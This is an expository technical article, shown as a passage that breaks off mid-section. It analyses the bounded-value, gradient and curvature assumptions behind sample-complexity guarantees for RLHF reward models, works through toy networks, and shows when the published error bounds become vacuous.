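# Bounded-Value, Gradient and Curvature Assumptions in Reward-Model Theory, and Whether Trained Networks Meet Them

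## Reward models and the three bounds assumed of them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the reward, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers train the model on human comparisons of responses and then use these rewards to train a language model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

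Comparisons cost money, so theorists have asked how many a reward model needs. Their theorems for neural networks usually assume that the network's output, gradient and second derivative stay below fixed constants. A correct theorem of this kind can still fail to give a useful guarantee for a particular trained network, because the network breaks the assumptions or because the constants are so large that the error bound is too loose.

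### Training on comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the reward model behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They took a GPT-3 model they had already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, removed the final layer, which predicts the next token, and trained the network to output a single scalar instead. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Nine ranked responses yield 36 pairs, so there were at most about 1.2 million comparisons. The network had 6 billion parameters, far more than the number of comparisons, so it was overparameterised.

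The way reward models are trained has changed little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard model as a decoder-only transformer, the architecture of most language models, trained on pairs of responses with a loss that uses only the output at the last token. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers mostly train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting.

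A formula has to connect scores with choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂,

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function.

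Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a lead of 5 gives it 99.3%. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every reward changes no probability. Adding a different constant for each prompt also changes none, as long as labelers compare only responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used this freedom to shift their rewards so that the labelers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A cap on raw rewards therefore depends partly on an offset that the comparisons cannot determine.

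The Bradley–Terry model itself assumes that a single ranking underlies the choices. Fang and colleagues point out that it fails for cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce. The model also treats disagreement between labelers as chance, and such disagreement is common. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

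Training then uses maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). A pair with tied rewards contributes 0.69 to this average, a lead of 2 for the winner contributes 0.13, and a lead of 2 for the loser contributes 2.13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, so it recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs and its calibration, rather than by reading its raw score as an absolute utility.

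### What a sample-complexity guarantee promises

Suppose the labelers' choices really do follow the Bradley–Terry model for some true parameter vector θ* of the network. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that θ* then minimises the loss when the data are unlimited, even for a nonlinear network. That leaves open how close one gets with a finite number of comparisons, and a sample-complexity guarantee is an answer to this question. Its form is: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n comparisons, the error is at most such-and-such. For a linear reward with d parameters, their simplified statement is

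error ≤ C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n).

Solving for n gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a target error, and halving the error takes four times as many. The problem is C, which absorbs the constants that the theorem assumes. If C is large enough, the right-hand side exceeds the largest error possible without any data, and the bound is vacuous.

Statistical analyses commonly treat the n comparisons as independent, but the 36 pairs from one labeler's ranking are not. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled such pairs into one data set, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit.

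Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the parameters, which is the distance between the fitted vector θ̂ and θ*. They weight this distance by the data matrix Σ, the average over comparisons of the outer product of the gradient of the reward difference with itself, so directions that the comparisons never tested contribute nothing. For a linear reward, the squared weighted distance equals the mean squared error in the reward differences of the training pairs. This equality does not generally hold for a neural network, where two quite different weight vectors may compute the same reward.

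Other theorems bound the error in reward differences directly, which is closer to what a user of the model cares about. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) contains an example for rewards between 0 and 1. The proof first bounds the error in the predicted probabilities and then converts it into an error in reward differences, using the smallest slope of the logistic function over the allowed range. (The lemma has the factor 2e, about 5.4, for this conversion. The quantities are squared, so the factor should be 4e², about 30. Slips of this kind do not matter for a rate, but they do matter for anyone who wants a number out.)

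Another quantity to bound is the loss of the resulting policy, the rule for choosing responses. This loss is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the policy picks, averaged over prompts. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on this loss that depends explicitly on the network's architecture.

Small parameter error does not ensure small policy loss. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with only four possible responses and a linear reward, in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons are collected, even though their bound on the weighted parameter error keeps shrinking. This can happen because a large error in the reward of a response that appears in few comparisons adds little to the weighted error, yet a maximising policy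 will pick that response if its reward is overestimated. They fix this by penalising responses that the data cover poorly, which makes the loss fall at a rate of 1/√n. Readers therefore need to check which error a theorem bounds before considering its constants.

### The assumption and its quantifier

For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues state their conditions in Assumption A.1. They write s for a prompt, a for a response and r_θ for the reward under parameters θ. For any θ in the set Θ_B, any s and any a, they require:

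- |r_θ(s, a)| ≤ α0 (bounded value)
- ‖∇r_θ(s, a)‖ ≤ α1 (bounded gradient)
- ‖∇²r_θ(s, a)‖ ≤ α2 (bounded Hessian)

The derivatives are with respect to the parameters, not the text. The gradient lists the rate at which the reward changes with each weight. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, measures how fast the gradient can change. Θ_B is the parameter ball, the set of parameter vectors of Euclidean length at most B. Zhu and colleagues also require the entries of θ to sum to zero. When each response has its own weight, this fixes the arbitrary constant that could be added to every reward. It has no such role in a neural network, so the ball is the constraint that matters there.

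This assumption is strong mainly because of the words "for any". The three inequalities must hold for every prompt and every response, including gibberish, and for every parameter vector in the ball, of which the trained network is only one. If the weights of a 6-billion-parameter network had a typical size of 0.02, its parameter vector would have a length of about 1,500, and a ball centred on zero would need at least that radius to contain it. Such a ball also contains networks in which one layer accounts for all of that length and the weights in every other layer are zero.

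A global constant holds over the whole ball and all inputs, while a local constant holds only near given parameters or inputs, such as the trained weights. Measurements give only local constants, and each measured value is a lower bound on the global one. A measured value above a claimed α1 therefore refutes the claim, but no measurement can confirm it.

### Two cases worked by hand

The first case is the linear reward r_θ = θᵀφ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a fixed feature vector of length at most L. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the reward's absolute value is at most the product of the lengths of θ and φ, so α0 = LB. The gradient is φ, so α1 = L. The gradient does not change with θ, so the Hessian is zero and α2 = 0. The assumption therefore holds exactly for every parameter vector in the ball, and the constants are easy to compute.

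This case corresponds to freezing the language model and training only the last layer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they hold φ fixed to simplify the analysis, and that InstructGPT's developers could train the features as well.

Now let one feature be trainable. The smallest two-layer network has one input x and two weights, r = v · tanh(wx), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Write T for tanh(wx) and S for 1 − T², which is the slope of tanh at wx. Then:

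- the value is vT
- the gradient has the entries T (for v) and vxS (for w)
- the Hessian has 0 for v twice, xS for v with w, and −2vx²TS for w twice

Suppose training ends at w = 0.5 and v = 1, and consider the input x = 2. Then T = 0.76, S = 0.42, and the reward is 0.76. The gradient is (0.76, 0.84), with length 1.13. The Hessian has 0.84 off the diagonal and −2.56 in the diagonal entry for w, so its spectral norm is 2.81.

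Assumption A.1 requires the maximum over the ball. Let B = 5, and let the inputs range from −2 to 2.

| | Linear reward θx, whole ball | Two-layer network, trained weights, x = 2 | Two-layer network, whole ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value (α0) | 10 | 0.76 | 4.78 |
| Gradient (α1) | 2 | 1.13 | 10 |
| Curvature (α2) | 0 | 2.81 | 15.5 |

The gradient of length 10 occurs at w = 0 and v = 5, where the network gives every input a reward of zero. No sensible training run would end there, but the assumption still covers it. Doubling the radius B doubles α1, whereas in the linear case B has no effect on the gradient. Doubling the range of inputs roughly quadruples α2. The value bound is modest because of tanh. Without it, the reward would be vwx, and its largest value in the same ball would be 25, growing with the square of the radius.

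The example also shows why parameter error is an awkward target for networks. The weights (w, v) = (−0.5, −1) give the same reward as (0.5, 1) for every input, yet the two vectors are 2.24 apart.

### Three constants called "Lipschitz"

A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its argument. Papers on reward models use the term for at least three different arguments, so a Lipschitz claim is unclear unless it specifies which one.

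The gradient bound makes the reward Lipschitz in the parameters: moving the weights by a distance t moves the reward of any fixed response by at most α1·t. (The curvature bound does the same one level up, for the gradient, which is why Zhu and colleagues label it "Lipschitz gradient" as well.)

The input-Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the reward can change when the weights are fixed and the text varies, or in practice the vectors that represent the text. For a linear reward, the parameter constant is the length of the features, at most L, and the input constant, with the features as input, is the length of the weights, at most B. In the two-layer example, the input constant over the whole ball is 12.5 and α1 is 10, and neither determines the other.

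Both ideas occur in a single theorem by Bubeck and Sellke (2021), *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They consider functions that depend smoothly on p parameters, which is a condition on the weights, and data of dimension d that satisfy a regularity condition. They show that any such function that fits n noisy data points more closely than the noise level must have an input-Lipschitz constant of order at least √(nd/p). *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) restates the smoothness condition as "J-Lipschitz parameterized functions", where J is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights and is different from the input-Lipschitz constant in the conclusion.

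As a function of the reward difference Δ, the loss −log σ(Δ) has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its slope has size 1 − σ(Δ), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) identifies as the weighting factor in the training gradient. This never exceeds 1 for any network, so the bound does not have to be assumed. The loss itself can grow without limit unless the reward difference is bounded. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) needs a ceiling on the loss of each comparison, and obtains it by assuming that the rewards are bounded. With rewards between −5 and 5, the ceiling is about 10.

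The constant of 1, which holds without further assumptions, is not enough to make the loss Lipschitz in the parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss in the parameters is the slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference, times the gradient of that difference, whose norm can reach 2α1. Papers that assume the loss is Lipschitz in the parameters usually rely on the gradient bound, even if they never name α1.

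### The order of the check

To judge whether a theorem's guarantee is useful for a particular reward model, one should first identify which error the theorem bounds, which constants it uses, and the inputs and parameters over which those constants must hold. The next step is to check the justification for the constants, since one that works only for a linear reward, or only near the trained weights, settles the question without any computation. After that, one measures each constant on the trained network and substitutes the values into the error bound. Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards grows with each of the three constants, and measured values are lower bounds on the true ones, so this gives the most favourable version of the guarantee. If even that version is vacuous, finding the exact global constants won't help, and it is better to look for a guarantee that rests on other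 conditions.

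## How the three bounds enter the error guarantee

Zhu and colleagues prove one bound on the parameter error for linear rewards (Lemma 3.1) and another for networks (Theorem A.2). Write e = θ̂ − θ* for the difference between the fitted and the true parameters, and ‖e‖_Σ = √(eᵀΣe) for its length weighted by the data matrix Σ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the linear bound is

‖e‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λB² )

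and the network bound is

‖e‖_(Σ+λI) ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α2/γ + α1·α2·B)·B² ).

Here d is the number of trainable parameters, n the number of comparisons and B the radius of the parameter ball. C is a universal constant, a number that is the same for every problem, and the paper does not compute it. The analyst chooses λ, which gives some weight to directions that no comparison tested. If the comparisons test every direction, λ can be zero, and the calculations below use that case. (With more parameters than comparisons, some directions always stay untested.)

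Setting the curvature bound α2 to 0 reduces the network error bound to the linear one. The gradient bound α1 appears only in a product with α2, so it also drops out in the linear case. The value bound α0 enters implicitly, by determining the minimum slope γ.

### The minimum slope

The minimum slope is γ = 1/(2 + exp(2α0) + exp(−2α0)). This is the slope of the logistic function at a reward difference of 2α0, the largest possible when both rewards lie between −α0 and α0. The slope is 1/4 when the rewards are equal, and once the difference is large, it falls by a factor of nearly e for each further point of difference.

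When the slope is small, comparisons carry little information about the size of a lead. A response that leads by 10 loses about 5 comparisons in 100,000, and one that leads by 11 loses about 2. Labelers would have to judge the same pair well over 100,000 times to tell the two cases apart.

Dividing all rewards by ten does not avoid the problem, because the smaller rewards imply different choice probabilities. Zhu and colleagues mention that the formula can include a temperature, a number that divides every reward, but the divided rewards then determine γ. Shifting all the rewards by a constant does help. If a model's rewards run from 95 to 105, subtracting 100 reduces α0 from 105 to 5, while the differences between rewards still never exceed 10.

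The paper is inconsistent about the exponent in γ. Lemma 3.1 has exp(LB), where L is the largest length of a feature vector. Since α0 = LB for a linear reward, this is half the exponent in Theorem A.2. The lemma's proof has reward differences ranging from −2LB to 2LB and uses the doubled exponent. The paper's theorem about rankings that the developer splits into pairs (where n counts rankings, not pairs) also uses the doubled exponent, as do Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) when they apply the lemma in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*.

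The doubled exponent is correct for rewards between −α0 and α0, whereas the one printed in the lemma would be correct if rewards ranged from 0 to α0. Nika and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the slope in their setting never falls below 0.197, but the constant in their theorem still shrinks as the allowed length of the parameter vector grows.

### The proof for a linear reward

Lemma 3.1 generalises a theorem in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) that covers the case where every response has its own weight. The proof has four steps. Let xᵢ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair i, and let ℓ be the average loss over the n pairs.

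**Curvature of the loss.** The Hessian of ℓ is the average over pairs of xᵢxᵢᵀ times the slope of the logistic function at that pair's reward difference. Every slope is at least γ, and the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ is Σ, so the Hessian is at least γΣ in every direction. The loss therefore rises at least quadratically as the parameters move away from θ*, once one subtracts its linear part:

ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ*) − ∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀe ≥ (γ/2)·‖e‖²_Σ.

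(The paper has γ in place of γ/2. C absorbs the difference.)

Since θ̂ minimises the loss, ℓ(θ̂) is at most ℓ(θ*), so we can drop the first two terms, which leaves (γ/2)·‖e‖²_Σ ≤ −∇ℓ(θ*)ᵀe. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most ‖e‖_Σ times the Σ⁻¹-weighted norm of ∇ℓ(θ*).

At the true parameters θ*, each pair contributes to the gradient its xᵢ times the gap between its label (1 or 0) and the true probability of a 1. These gaps average zero because the Bradley–Terry model is assumed to be correct at θ*, so the gradient there is only noise. *A tail inequality for quadratic forms of subgaussian random vectors* (Hsu, Kakade and Zhang, 2011) gives a general bound on the squared length of such noise. It implies that the squared weighted length of the gradient is at most a constant times (d + log(1/δ))/n, where d is the number of directions in which noise can push the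 estimate and log(1/δ) grows with the confidence required.

Dividing both sides by γ·‖e‖_Σ gives an error of order √((d + log(1/δ))/n)/γ. Moving γ inside the square root gives the γ² in the lemma.

The first step uses the value bound, and none of the three constants affects the noise. Halving γ therefore doubles the error bound and quadruples the number of comparisons needed for a given error.

### The linear bound in numbers

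For a linear reward, the bound is easy to interpret because ‖e‖_Σ is the root-mean-square error in the reward differences of the training pairs. The table uses d = 4,096, a common width for the final layer of a language model, with n = 100,000 comparisons, 95% confidence, λ = 0 and C = 1. Its figures are calculated from these inputs and do not come from the paper.

| | α0 = 1 | α0 = 5 |
|---|---|---|
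| Minimum slope γ | 0.105 | 0.000045 |
| Bound on the error | 1.93 | 4,460 |
| Largest possible error, 4α0 | 4 | 20 |
| Bound with the exponent printed in Lemma 3.1 | 1.03 | 30 |
| Comparisons needed for a bound of 0.1 | 3.7 × 10⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |

The error can be at most 4α0, because the true and fitted reward differences both lie between −2α0 and 2α0. At α0 = 5 this maximum is 20, and the bound is vacuous because it is over 200 times that value. Lowering the bound to 20 would take about 5 billion comparisons, and InstructGPT's reward model was trained on at most 1.2 million.

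At α0 = 1 the bound is below 4, but an untrained model that gives every response the same reward already has an error of at most 2.

Setting C to 1 is reasonable for this example. The gap between a label and its probability varies within an interval of length 1. Combining this with Hsu and colleagues' inequality and the first-order condition for a minimum gives a C of about 0.5. The bounds would then be about 1 and 2,300, and the correction matters only for the first.

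Much of the looseness comes from the squared γ. The proof uses the smallest allowed slope for every pair, although many pairs may be closely matched, with a slope near 1/4. It also treats every label as about as noisy as one from a closely matched pair. The variance of a label is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of winning, and this equals the slope of the logistic function at the true difference. A lopsided pair therefore contributes little information but also little noise, and the proof accounts only for the reduced information.

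Zhu and colleagues' large-sample result (Theorem 4.3) accounts for both effects. If every true difference in the example were 1, where the slope is 0.197, the root-mean-square error for large n would be about √(d/(0.197·n)), whatever α0 is. That gives 0.46 with 100,000 comparisons, and reaching 0.1 would take about 2.1 million comparisons rather than 2 × 10¹⁴. The formula is a limit and guarantees nothing at any particular n, but it suggests that a vacuous bound is little evidence of how well the model has learned.

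### What changes for a network

For a network, let fᵢ(θ) be the reward difference of pair i under parameters θ, and let yᵢ be 1 if the first response won and 0 if it lost. The Hessian of the loss now has two parts:

∇²ℓ(θ) = average over i of [ σ′(fᵢ)·∇fᵢ∇fᵢᵀ − (yᵢ − σ(fᵢ))·∇²fᵢ ].

The first part, the outer-product term, has the same form as in the linear case, with the gradient of the reward difference in place of xᵢ. The value bound again ensures that the slope σ′(fᵢ) is at least γ.

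The second part is zero for a linear reward, because the reward's second derivatives are zero. In a network it can be negative in some directions, so the loss can curve downwards. The proof uses the curvature bound to limit this effect. The factor yᵢ − σ(fᵢ) is at most 1 in size, and ∇²fᵢ is the difference of two Hessians, each with spectral norm at most α2, so the second part lowers the curvature of the loss by at most 2α2.

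There is a further complication. The Hessian at θ contains the gradients at θ, but Σ contains the gradients at θ*. By the curvature bound, ∇fᵢ changes by at most 2α2 per unit of distance between the two. Replacing one set of gradients with the other produces a cross term, a product of a gradient (limited by α1) and a change of gradient (limited by α2 times B). For any direction v, the outcome is

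vᵀ∇²ℓ(θ)v ≥ γ·‖v‖²_Σ − 2α2·(1 + 2γ·α1·B)·‖v‖².

(The gradient of a reward difference can have length 2α1, and two points in the ball can be 2B apart. The proof uses α1 and B here, which makes the cross term up to four times too small. C can absorb this too.)

The optimality and noise steps are as before. Since θ̂ and θ* both lie in the ball, ‖e‖² is at most 4B², and inserting this into the negative term gives

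γ·‖e‖²_Σ ≤ √(C₁·(d + log(1/δ))/n)·‖e‖_Σ + 8α2·(1 + 2γ·α1·B)·B².

Dividing by γ turns the last term into 8α2·B²/γ + 16α1·α2·B³. Theorem A.2 leaves the factors 8 and 16 to the universal constant.

| Step | What it uses |
|---|---|
| Outer-product part of the Hessian | α0, through γ |
| Second-derivative part | α2 |
| Replacing gradients at θ with those at θ* | α1, α2, B |
| Optimality of θ̂ | none of the constants |
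| Noise in the gradient at θ* | d, n and δ |
| Solving for the error | γ, B |

The proof needs only part of Assumption A.1. It uses the value and curvature bounds only for the training pairs and only on the straight line from θ* to θ̂, and it uses the gradient bound only at θ*. The theorem assumes the bounds everywhere in the ball because θ* is unknown and θ̂ depends on the data. The proof would also work for a ball centred on the pre-trained weights, as long as it contained θ*, and that ball could have a much smaller radius.

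The optimality step is a stronger assumption for a network than for a linear reward. With a linear reward the loss is convex, so gradient descent can find the minimum. A network's loss generally isn't convex, and training may stop elsewhere. The proof only requires the training loss at θ̂ to be no higher than at θ*, which is often true of a network that has fitted some of the noise in the labels. Zhu and colleagues allow for an excess training loss ε by adding it to the inequality, which adds about √(ε/γ) to the final error. At α0 = 5, an ε of only 0.01 adds about 15.

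### Why the residual term stays

The residual term, (α2/γ + α1·α2·B)·B², does not contain n. Zhu and colleagues state that the dependence on α2 does not vanish as n goes to infinity, and they leave open how to obtain a vanishing rate for nonlinear rewards.

The proof subtracts 2α2 at every θ, including θ*, because it assumes the worst case for curvature. At θ*, the factors yᵢ − σ(fᵢ) are zero-mean noise, so their products with the second derivatives would average out as the data grow. At any other θ, these factors have a nonzero mean, equal to the gap between the true and predicted probabilities, which more data do not remove.

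One might expect a better proof to get rid of the term, but for the quantity that Theorem A.2 bounds this is impossible in general. Take the two-weight network r = v·tanh(wx) again, with true weights (w, v) = (0.5, 1). The equivalent weights (−0.5, −1) fit any data set equally well, so the maximum-likelihood rule may return either. Suppose that all comparisons are between the inputs 2 and 0. The gradient of the reward difference at the true weights is then (0.84, 0.76), and its product with the error vector (−1, −2) is −2.36. The weighted parameter error is 2.36 however many comparisons there are, while the error in every reward is zero. (The condition that the weights sum to zero excludes this pair of vectors, but (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5) lead to the same problem.)

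A guarantee whose error vanishes must therefore rule out such duplicates or measure the error in some other way, for example in reward differences.

### When the residual term is small enough

Even with unlimited data, Theorem A.2 is useful only if the residual term leaves a bound below what one knows without data. The gradient of a reward difference has length at most 2α1, and e has length at most 2B, so ‖e‖_Σ can never exceed 4α1·B. With C = 1, the residual term beats this trivial bound when

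√(α2/γ + α1·α2·B)·B < 4α1·B, which simplifies to **α2/γ + α1·α2·B < 16α1²**.

This condition follows from the theorem but does not appear in the paper. It is lenient because it omits the factors 8 and 16 from the proof, which would make the limit on α2 between eight and sixteen times stricter. Changing the units of the weights does not affect the condition. If all weights become c times larger, B is multiplied by c, α1 is divided by c, and α2 is divided by c², so the ratio of the two sides stays the same.

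Both terms on the left are positive, so each must be below 16α1² by itself. For the first, this means α2/α1² < 16γ. The ratio α2/α1² has a simple meaning. Where the gradient has length α1, a step of length 1/α1 along it moves the reward by about one point, and during that step the gradient changes by at most a fraction α2/α1² of its length. The limit on this fraction depends heavily on the value bound:

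| Value bound α0 | Largest allowed change of gradient per point of reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 168% |
| 2 | 28% |
| 5 | 0.07% |

The first term hardly restricts the network when rewards lie between −1 and 1. But when they lie between −5 and 5, the gradient must change by less than 1% as the reward crosses its whole range, so the reward has to be almost exactly linear in the weights.

The second term gives α2·B < 16α1. Reversing a gradient of length α1 takes a distance of at least 2α1/α2, which this condition makes greater than B/8, so the gradient can change only gradually relative to the size of the ball. With B = 1,500, roughly the length of the parameter vector in a network of InstructGPT's size, α2 must be below about 0.011·α1.

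The two-weight tanh network fails the test. Over the ball of radius 5, with inputs from −2 to 2, it has α0 = 4.78, α1 = 10 and α2 = 15.5, so the left-hand side is about 220,000 and the right-hand side is 1,600. The residual term alone gives an error bound of about 2,350, compared with a trivial bound of 200.

The result is much more favourable if we use only the values at the trained weights for the input 2 (0.76, 1.13 and 2.81), but the left-hand side is still 35 and the right-hand side is 20. Theorem A.2 therefore gives no information about this network, even with infinitely many comparisons.

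Beating the trivial bound is also a low standard. For the residual term to allow a weighted error of 0.1, with α0 = 5 and B = 1,500, the first term alone requires α2 to be below 2 × 10⁻¹³. A network with α2 that small would be effectively linear, and Lemma 3.1 would work just as well.

### From parameter error to rewards and policies

For a network, unlike a linear reward, ∇fᵢ(θ*)ᵀe is only a first-order estimate of the error in pair i's reward difference. By Taylor's theorem, the actual error differs from this estimate by at most α2·‖e‖², which can be as large as 4α2·B². The root-mean-square error in reward differences is therefore at most ‖e‖_Σ + 4α2·B², so converting the guarantee into one about rewards adds a second term that more data do not shrink.

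The weighted error can also be much too small. If both true weights of the tanh network are zero, its gradient is zero for every input, and so is Σ. Every fitted network then has a weighted error of zero, even one whose rewards are far from the true rewards. Only the term 4α2·B² covers that case.

What happens to the error when someone trains a policy on the rewards is clearest in the linear case. Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic method considers all parameter vectors in the ball that lie within the error bound of θ̂. It scores each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these vectors, and picks the policy with the best score. Theorem 3.2 bounds the resulting policy's loss by a product of two factors, up to a constant:

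(bound on the parameter error) × ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)·(φ̄ − v)‖.

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector of the best responses, and v can be any reference vector, because subtracting the same vector from all features does not change the rankings. The second factor measures coverage and is large when the comparisons provide little information about the features of the best responses. Cauchy–Schwarz again gives a product of the two factors, so good coverage can reduce the effect of a loose parameter bound and poor coverage magnifies it.

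Nika and colleagues bound the loss of a policy trained with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Apart from a term for this penalty, their bound is also a product, but its coverage factor is for the least-tested direction, ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2)‖. Their feature vectors have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4. With 4,096 features, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 4/4,096, so the factor is at least 32 when λ = 0.

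Multiplying this by the bound of 1.93 from the linear example gives 62, although a policy can lose at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With constants set to 1, the product is at least 1 for every λ until there are about 380 million comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues say that one can build the same kind of pessimistic method for a neural network on Theorem A.2, though they note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in that case. The radius of the set of parameter vectors to consider would then include the residual term. Beyond some point, collecting more comparisons would therefore neither shrink the set nor tighten the guarantee for the policy.

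## What other reward-learning guarantees assume

Theorem A.2 needs its derivative bounds because it bounds the error in the parameters. Other theorems bound different errors, and the type of error usually shows what the proof had to assume. Bounding the distance between parameter vectors requires conditions on derivatives with respect to the weights, while bounding a loss or an accuracy requires a limit on how many sufficiently different functions the network can compute. If the input dimension appears in the exponent of the rate, the theorem probably assumes that the true reward is smooth.

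### Averaging out the label noise

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, keep the parameter error and remove the residual term. (The PDF carries the date March 2025, while the journal's own record gives 2026.)

The residual term arises because Zhu and colleagues' proof assumes the worst case for curvature even at the true parameters θ*, where the label noise averages out. Chen and colleagues use this averaging to show that, at θ*, each entry of the second-derivative part of the loss's Hessian shrinks as 1/√n. They then bound how much each entry can change between θ* and the fitted parameters. The amount they subtract from the curvature is therefore proportional to the distance from θ*, plus a term that vanishes as n grows. They also plot the size of the second-derivative part at the fitted parameters in a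 two-parameter toy problem. Averaged over 100 runs, it falls at about 1/√n.

Bounding the change in an entry requires two new constants, c1 and c2. Over the whole ball, every entry of the reward's Hessian must be at most c1 in absolute value, and the gradient of every entry must have length at most c2, which is a condition on third derivatives. These bounds are needed alongside the usual α0, α1 and α2. The smallest eigenvalue μ of the data matrix Σ must also be positive.

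With λ = 0, the proof arrives at a quadratic inequality for the weighted error x = ‖e‖_Σ:

−a2·x² + a1·x − a0 ≤ 0, where

- a0 = √( (d + 2√(d·log(2/δ)) + 2·log(2/δ)) / n )
- a1 = γ − (d·c1/μ)·√( 8·log(2d²/δ) / n )
- a2 = (8γ·α1·α2 + d·α1·c1 + 2d·c2) / μ^(3/2)

Once n is large enough for the quadratic to have real roots, the inequality allows two possibilities: x is below the smaller root or above the larger one. The smaller root is close to a0/γ for large n, which is the rate for a linear reward. To rule out the larger root, the theorem requires the ball to be so small that no error inside it could reach that far. With unlimited data, this means

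B < γ / (4·α1·a2).

(The proof drops a factor of ½ from the Taylor expansion, but its bound on the noise is twice as large as it needs to be, and the two cancel.)

The limit on B is severe. The eigenvalues of Σ sum to at most 4α1², so μ is at most 4α1²/d. With the other constants fixed, the largest permitted B therefore shrinks at least as fast as d^(−5/2).

The paper uses a ball centred on zero. For a neural network, the condition generally cannot hold on such a ball, because the ball contains duplicates like those of the tanh network. Swapping two different hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different parameter vector at the same distance from zero with the same rewards. When μ is positive, the parameter error between the two vectors does not vanish, so B must exceed the limit.

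A ball centred on the true weights can exclude such duplicates. For the two-weight network r = v·tanh(wx) with true weights (w, v) = (0.5, 1), suppose half the comparisons are between the inputs 2 and −2 and half are between 1 and −1. Then μ = 0.042, and over inputs from −2 to 2 the new constants are c1 = 2.56 and c2 = 5.6 at these weights. The largest permitted radius is about 0.000009, so one would already have to know both weights to about five decimal places to use the theorem on this network. At 95% confidence, the quadratic has real roots only above roughly 7 trillion comparisons.

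Chen and colleagues say their bound is tighter than Zhu and colleagues'. This is true when the bound's conditions hold and the sample size exceeds some threshold, which Chen and colleagues do not compute. Their second theorem replaces Σ at θ* with Σ at the fitted parameters, which one can calculate. The constants α1, α2, c1 and c2 must still hold over the ball, so the bound is only partly computable.

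If μ is zero, they describe the bound as empty. μ is always zero when a network has more parameters than there are comparisons. In their example of what can go wrong, the reward is linear with three weights, and the third weight affects only one of four responses. That response is the best of the four, but no comparison includes it. The pessimistic method never chooses it, because its reward could be very low and still be consistent with the data.

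The example suggests collecting comparisons that raise μ, and they tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using its built-in reward as the truth. They trained a reward model with 84 parameters on 100 comparisons, added 50 trajectories chosen either at random or to maximise the smallest eigenvalue, and retrained it. They measured accuracy on 10,000 comparisons.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with the true reward |
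|---|---|---|
| 100 initial comparisons | 73.39% | 0.57 |
| With 50 random trajectories | 77.43% | 0.68 |
| With 50 selected trajectories | 96.43% | 0.99 |

The improvement is large, although the paper reports no spread over repeated runs. It supports the selection rule, which needs only gradients at the current weights. It provides little evidence for the error bound, because the paper does not report α1, c1 or c2 for this network or check the limit on B. The network also has only 84 parameters, so 100 comparisons can be enough to make μ positive, whereas they would not be enough for a language model.

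### The same conditions on a policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses β·log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) as the reward, where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β controls how strongly training penalises moving away from π₀. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) modifies the loss for data in which each label is flipped with a known probability ε.

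Their policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(f_θ(s, a)), where f_θ is a neural network. Assumption 4.1 places the three bounds of Assumption A.1 on f_θ, with the same "for any" quantifier. They justify this in general terms, saying it "is quite common for establishing convergence for policy gradient methods". They note that a linear f_θ satisfies the assumption, but offer no argument that a neural network does.

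The curvature condition also has a slip. The bound ∇²f_θ ⪯ α2·I limits how strongly f_θ can curve upwards but not downwards. It is described as making the gradients Lipschitz, which requires a limit in both directions.

Theorem 4.2 closely follows Theorem A.2:

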